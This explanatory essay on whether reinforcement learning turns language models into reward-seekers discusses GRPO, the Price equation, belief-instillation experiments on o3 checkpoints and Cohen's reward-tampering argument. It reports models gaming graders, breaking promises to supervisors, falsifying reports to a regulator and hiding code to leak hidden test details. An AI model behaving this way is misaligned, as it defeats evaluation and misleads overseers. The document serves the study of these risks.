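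A policy that samples its answers acts at random, as a Thompson sampler does, but its randomness need not reflect its beliefs. A Thompson sampler that gives the signal hypothesis a probability of 5% tampers in 5% of rounds. A language model could write, when asked, that there is a 5% chance that only the grader's score matters, and still tamper in one answer in a billion, because nothing in the training loop makes the two numbers agree. The loop also doesn't normally give extra reward for uncertain or informative answers, as optimism or an information-gain objective would.

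One common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the policy write several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average. Suppose the policy writes 16 answers, with the rewards from the worked example, 0.6 for working and 1 for tampering. If all 16 answers do the task without tampering, their scores equal the average, and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. If one answer tampers, the average rises to 0.625. GRPO divides each score's difference from the average by the group's standard deviation, here 0.097, so the tampering answer gets about +3.9 and the others about −0.26 each. Because of this division, these values would be the same if the reward for tampering were only 0.604. GRPO therefore can't reinforce a hack until the policy samples it, but it then reinforces the hack strongly.

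The size of the training run determines how rare a behaviour can be and still appear. With a million prompts, the policy writes 16 million answers. If it tampers once in a million answers, about 16 will involve tampering, but at once in a billion, there is only a 1.6% chance that any will.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the same limit with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, a trait's average changes in proportion to the covariance between the trait and reproductive success. With reward in place of reproductive success, the covariance for a behaviour that appears with probability *p* and earns δ more than the alternative is

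*p*(1 − *p*)δ.

For tampering, δ is 0.4, so the covariance is 0.019 when *p* is 0.05 and about 50,000 times smaller when *p* is one in a million. If no sampled action displays a trait, the trait can't become more or less common, even if it correlates with reward.

A Bayesian agent can avoid this limit. In the worked example, a neutral probe makes tampering attractive to an agent that has never tampered. A language model might do something similar by generalising. Rewarding it for reading a grading script could also make it more likely to edit the script, but the training loop doesn't guarantee this.

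*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* compares training to Bayesian updating. A pattern of thought spreads to the extent that it leads to behaviour that gets it selected, and its final likelihood also depends on its starting likelihood. The comparison is exact in one idealised case, where the difference in reward acts as the evidence does in Bayes' rule. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a constant β times the policy's KL divergence from the starting model. If tampering earns 0.4 more reward, the policy that best trades off reward against this penalty has odds of tampering equal to the starting odds times *e* to the power 0.4/β. With starting odds of one in a million, this ideal policy tampers in 0.3% of answers when β is 0.05 and in 99.8% when β is 0.02. But a real training run approaches the ideal only through the answers it samples,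 and it may never sample one that tampers.

The solution a model learns can therefore depend on the strategies it explores first, which *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls a rich-get-richer effect. Language models also start out very differently from the agents in the earlier calculations, which had almost no chance of completing a ten-step test by random actions. A language model has learned from human text how people carry out whole plans, including plans for cheating, so it could be quite likely to take the right ten steps from the start.

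### Bandit problems in text

A language model can see its rewards if somebody writes them into the prompt. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) described slot-machine problems in text to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and had the models choose a machine each round. The only combination of model and prompt they tried that explored satisfactorily was GPT-4 with instructions to reason step by step and a summary of past results in place of the raw history. In a typical failure, the model settled on one machine early and never returned to the best one.

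In the experiment mentioned earlier, Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) divided Thompson sampling into steps and prompted language models to carry them out. The models could follow the rule on a very small problem but not on a slightly larger one. The experiment tested the ability to carry out a given exploration rule, which is different from the ability to choose to explore.

The models in both studies are now far behind the best, so their failures are a baseline and don't show what current models can't do. The studies do show that a model can know about exploration, as GPT-4 certainly did from its training text, and still explore badly. A similar model with a camera might explain fluently how to test its reward channel but never do it.

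### Hacks found by accident and by reasoning

A reward hack is a way to get a high score without doing what the task was for. A policy can find one by accident, without any idea of what a grader is. For example, it might happen to skip a difficult test, get a high score because no test fails, and skip more tests in future. A policy could also reason about what the grader checks and write an answer to satisfy it.

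*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of the second kind. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, studied checkpoints (intermediate versions) of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training. In one case, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4. In another, a model added an irrelevant piece of code because a hidden grading script checked for it.

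The researchers designed evaluations to reveal this behaviour and counted how often it occurred in two checkpoints. The checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts, and took final actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Each checkpoint must therefore have acted on the grader without reasoning openly about it in at least 7% of transcripts. Some of those actions could be habits, and others could follow from reasoning that the model didn't write down.

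Evidence from inside the networks suggests that some of it is unwritten reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor reading the network's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. They also cite its report on Claude Fable 5, in which the network represented easily hacked environments differently from others, and the difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is better evidence than a transcript because it shows that the model was using the representation to earn reward.

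Reasoning can make a rare hack much easier to find. Suppose a policy would produce a hack by accident once in a million answers. If it considers the grader in 1% of answers and works out the hack in 10% of those, it will produce the hack once in a thousand answers. The optimiser will then reinforce the reasoning along with the hack, and the reasoning may help with other tasks where the hack itself wouldn't work.

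But an increase in reasoning about graders doesn't prove that the reasoning earns reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* includes a simulation in which reward depends only on the quality of an action. A second trait had no effect on reward, but training made it more common when it tended to accompany high quality and rarer when it tended to accompany low quality. Comments about graders could spread in the same way if they happened to appear in careful answers.

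These figures also come from models that had already had some training. They show how often models target graders at that stage, but not whether a run's first successful hack came from an accident or from reasoning. Developers could find out by keeping the earliest rewarded examples of each hack and the reasoning that preceded them.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the shorter account that Højmark and colleagues wrote for OpenAI's alignment blog, calls a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model should change its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader change, whereas an accidental habit should continue whatever the model believes. Højmark and colleagues built their main experiment on this difference.

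To change the models' beliefs, the researchers trained them further on invented memos, articles and textbooks that treated a false claim as true. They did this instead of putting the claim in the prompt because a capable model might not believe the prompt, or might recognise a test and give the answer it thought the testers wanted. The documents described what graders and others prefer but didn't show any model complying with those preferences, so the trained models had no example to copy.

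Changing one belief would have been ambiguous. If a model learns that the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, it may start writing them because it assumes that users like them too. The researchers therefore gave the grader and another authority opposite preferences, and trained a second copy of the model on the reverse. With *f* for a feature of the code, the measure is

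(rate of *f* when the grader wants *f* and the other authority doesn't) − (rate of *f* when their preferences are swapped).

A positive result means that the model sides with the grader.

The other authority was the users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, an invented European law. The researchers tested three coding style choices, including single or double quotation marks, at four stages of the o3 run. For each stage, they trained 36 separate copies on about 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) each. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the other authorities grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The gaps among those other authorities changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python problems but mixed on some other tasks, and the researchers don't know why.

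The next experiment tested honesty instead of the use of quotation marks. In one evaluation, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but can't finish its programming task without it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

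| Checkpoint | Grader wants the task finished | Grader wants honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The odds of breaking the promise were higher in the copy whose grader wanted the task finished, by a factor of about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. Before any of the documents, the late checkpoint had broken its promise about 87% of the time. Learning that the grader wanted the task finished therefore changed little, which would make sense if the model already assumed it. A second evaluation, in which the model is under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

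The researchers considered several other explanations for the trend, such as later checkpoints absorbing the documents better, and found none adequate. The small changes for authorities other than the grader support that conclusion. They also checked the method on versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that they had trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right authority, but it scored the user-pleasing version as slightly favouring the grader in three of four evaluations. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader. If the method is biased towards the grader, the absolute numbers are too high, but the bias could produce the trend only if it grew during training.

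The method can also help separate habits from reasoning. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained two models to hack their rewards. The average gap towards the grader for list comprehensions rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the hacking version, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood reported that its training had instilled hacking less strongly in the Kimi model, which may have learned narrower tricks that depend less on any belief about graders.

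*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, by a course participant writing as vigji (2026), reports an attempt to replicate this effect in Olmo 3, an open model. The attempt was possible because Olmo 3's developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect didn't appear. Olmo 3 is a different model with a different training run, so this doesn't contradict the o3 result, but it counts against the idea that any reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers will produce reward-seeking.

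In the terms of the camera example, the late o3 checkpoint often behaved as though only the grader's judgement counted, whatever the developers wanted. This is close to the signal hypothesis, although using single quotation marks to please a grader is very different from taking control of it. The experiment isn't evidence that the model would test its reward channel, because the model learned about the grader from documents the researchers gave it. The evaluations measured how it used that information, not whether it would have sought the information itself.

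### Varied training

The o3 results raise the question of what kind of training makes reward-seeking spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that quantifies the pressures making a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Researchers have mostly discussed these pressures qualitatively. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

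This could happen because, when the number of training tasks is fixed, more variety leaves less practice at each kind of task. Suppose developers train a model on 10,000 tasks, divided evenly among ten kinds. The model gets 1,000 chances to learn the skills specific to each kind, but it would get only ten if there were a thousand kinds. A habit of working out what the grader rewards could be useful in all 10,000 tasks in both cases, so its advantage over the specific skills grows with variety.

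*Physics of RL* had found this pattern earlier in a toy model. The less likely reward-seeking was at the start, the more varied the training had to be before reward-seeking took over. The boundary was roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability meant that variety had to increase by about the same factor. Even a very unlikely behavior could take over with enough variety, as long as the policy sometimes produced it.

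A reader's comment on *Physics of RL* points out that arithmetic also works across many environments and isn't reward-seeking. The same is true of following the user's instructions carefully. Varied training would favour reward-seeking over following instructions only when the grader's preferences and the instructions differ often enough for reward-seeking to score higher. Better graders might therefore prevent training from favouring reward-seeking, even when the training is very varied.

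The prediction is a reason to expect models to learn the signal hypothesis, or at least to act as if they had. An account of reward based on the state of the world has to describe each kind of task separately, while "the grader's score" covers them all. But training can select for this behaviour without any deliberate test by the model, if the policy occasionally produces reward-seeking answers and they score better.

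### Whether reward becomes the goal

The objection to Cohen's first assumption is that reward shapes a policy without becoming its goal. A robot rewarded for throwing away trash will become better at recognising trash, looking for it and picking it up. The reward strengthens whatever the network was doing when the reward arrived, but the network need not represent reward at all. An agent that doesn't represent reward has no hypotheses about its cause, and so has no reason to test them.

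In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen accepts part of this objection, agreeing that an agent could play superhuman chess by trying to win, without thinking about reward. But Cohen argues that if designers kept giving a competent agent unfamiliar video games and let it play each one 50 times, it couldn't know beforehand what earns points, so it would have to test ideas about what causes reward. The objectors answered that people bring expectations about what counts as success and revise them for each game. Cohen regards this as the same behaviour, since reward measures success in the game. Cohen also argues that an agent that had found testing such ideas useful in games would then consider doing it elsewhere.

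The objectors also point out that people don't generally try to maximise dopamine, the brain chemical often compared to a reward signal. Cohen answers that this would matter only if people learned all their goals from reward, and many human desires, such as attraction to other people, are plainly innate. People may even have evolved instincts that make shortcuts to dopamine unappealing. This weakens the comparison for both sides, because human behaviour is then poor evidence about a system that learns only from reward. Language models don't learn only from reward either, since they learn from an enormous amount of human writing before they receive any reward, and could acquire aims from it.

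The video game argument is convincing for an agent that sees its rewards and has to learn from them quickly, but it establishes less than Cohen needs. To do well, the player has to test whether coins or enemies earn points, but it doesn't have to test, or even consider, whether points come from the game or from the memory cell that stores the score. Cohen's further claim that the agent would at least consider the reward channel depends on the agent generalising from the first kind of question to the second. Cohen allows only a 10% chance that the assumption fails for even one advanced agent in twenty, which seems too confident when the agent might not generalise this way.

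The o3 results are evidence against the strongest version of the objection, which is that trained models don't represent reward or act on it. They are compatible with the more careful version, which is that reward doesn't generally become the goal. If thoughts about graders precede high scores, reward will strengthen those thoughts just as it strengthens picking up trash. The objectors' account of learning therefore explains how a model could come to seek reward, and the Olmo result fits their view that this need not happen.

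The results also don't show that reward is a model's final goal. Højmark and colleagues' definition includes models that satisfy the grader only to avoid modification or to gain influence later. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motivations are at least as plausible as reward-seeking and carry different risks. A model that aimed to avoid modification might have good reason to leave its grader alone if tampering would probably lead its developers to retrain it.

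A model that used its own actions to find out what determines its score would give Cohen's argument more support. Højmark and colleagues report a case that comes close, from an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In its intermediate submissions, the model hid code that revealed information about the task's hidden tests. The model was deliberately gathering information about a grader on an unfamiliar task. But the code revealed what the tests checked, which could help a model that wanted to do the task properly as well as one that wanted only the score. To test its reward channel, the model would have had to make the tests pass while leaving the task undone, then see whether the reward still arrived.
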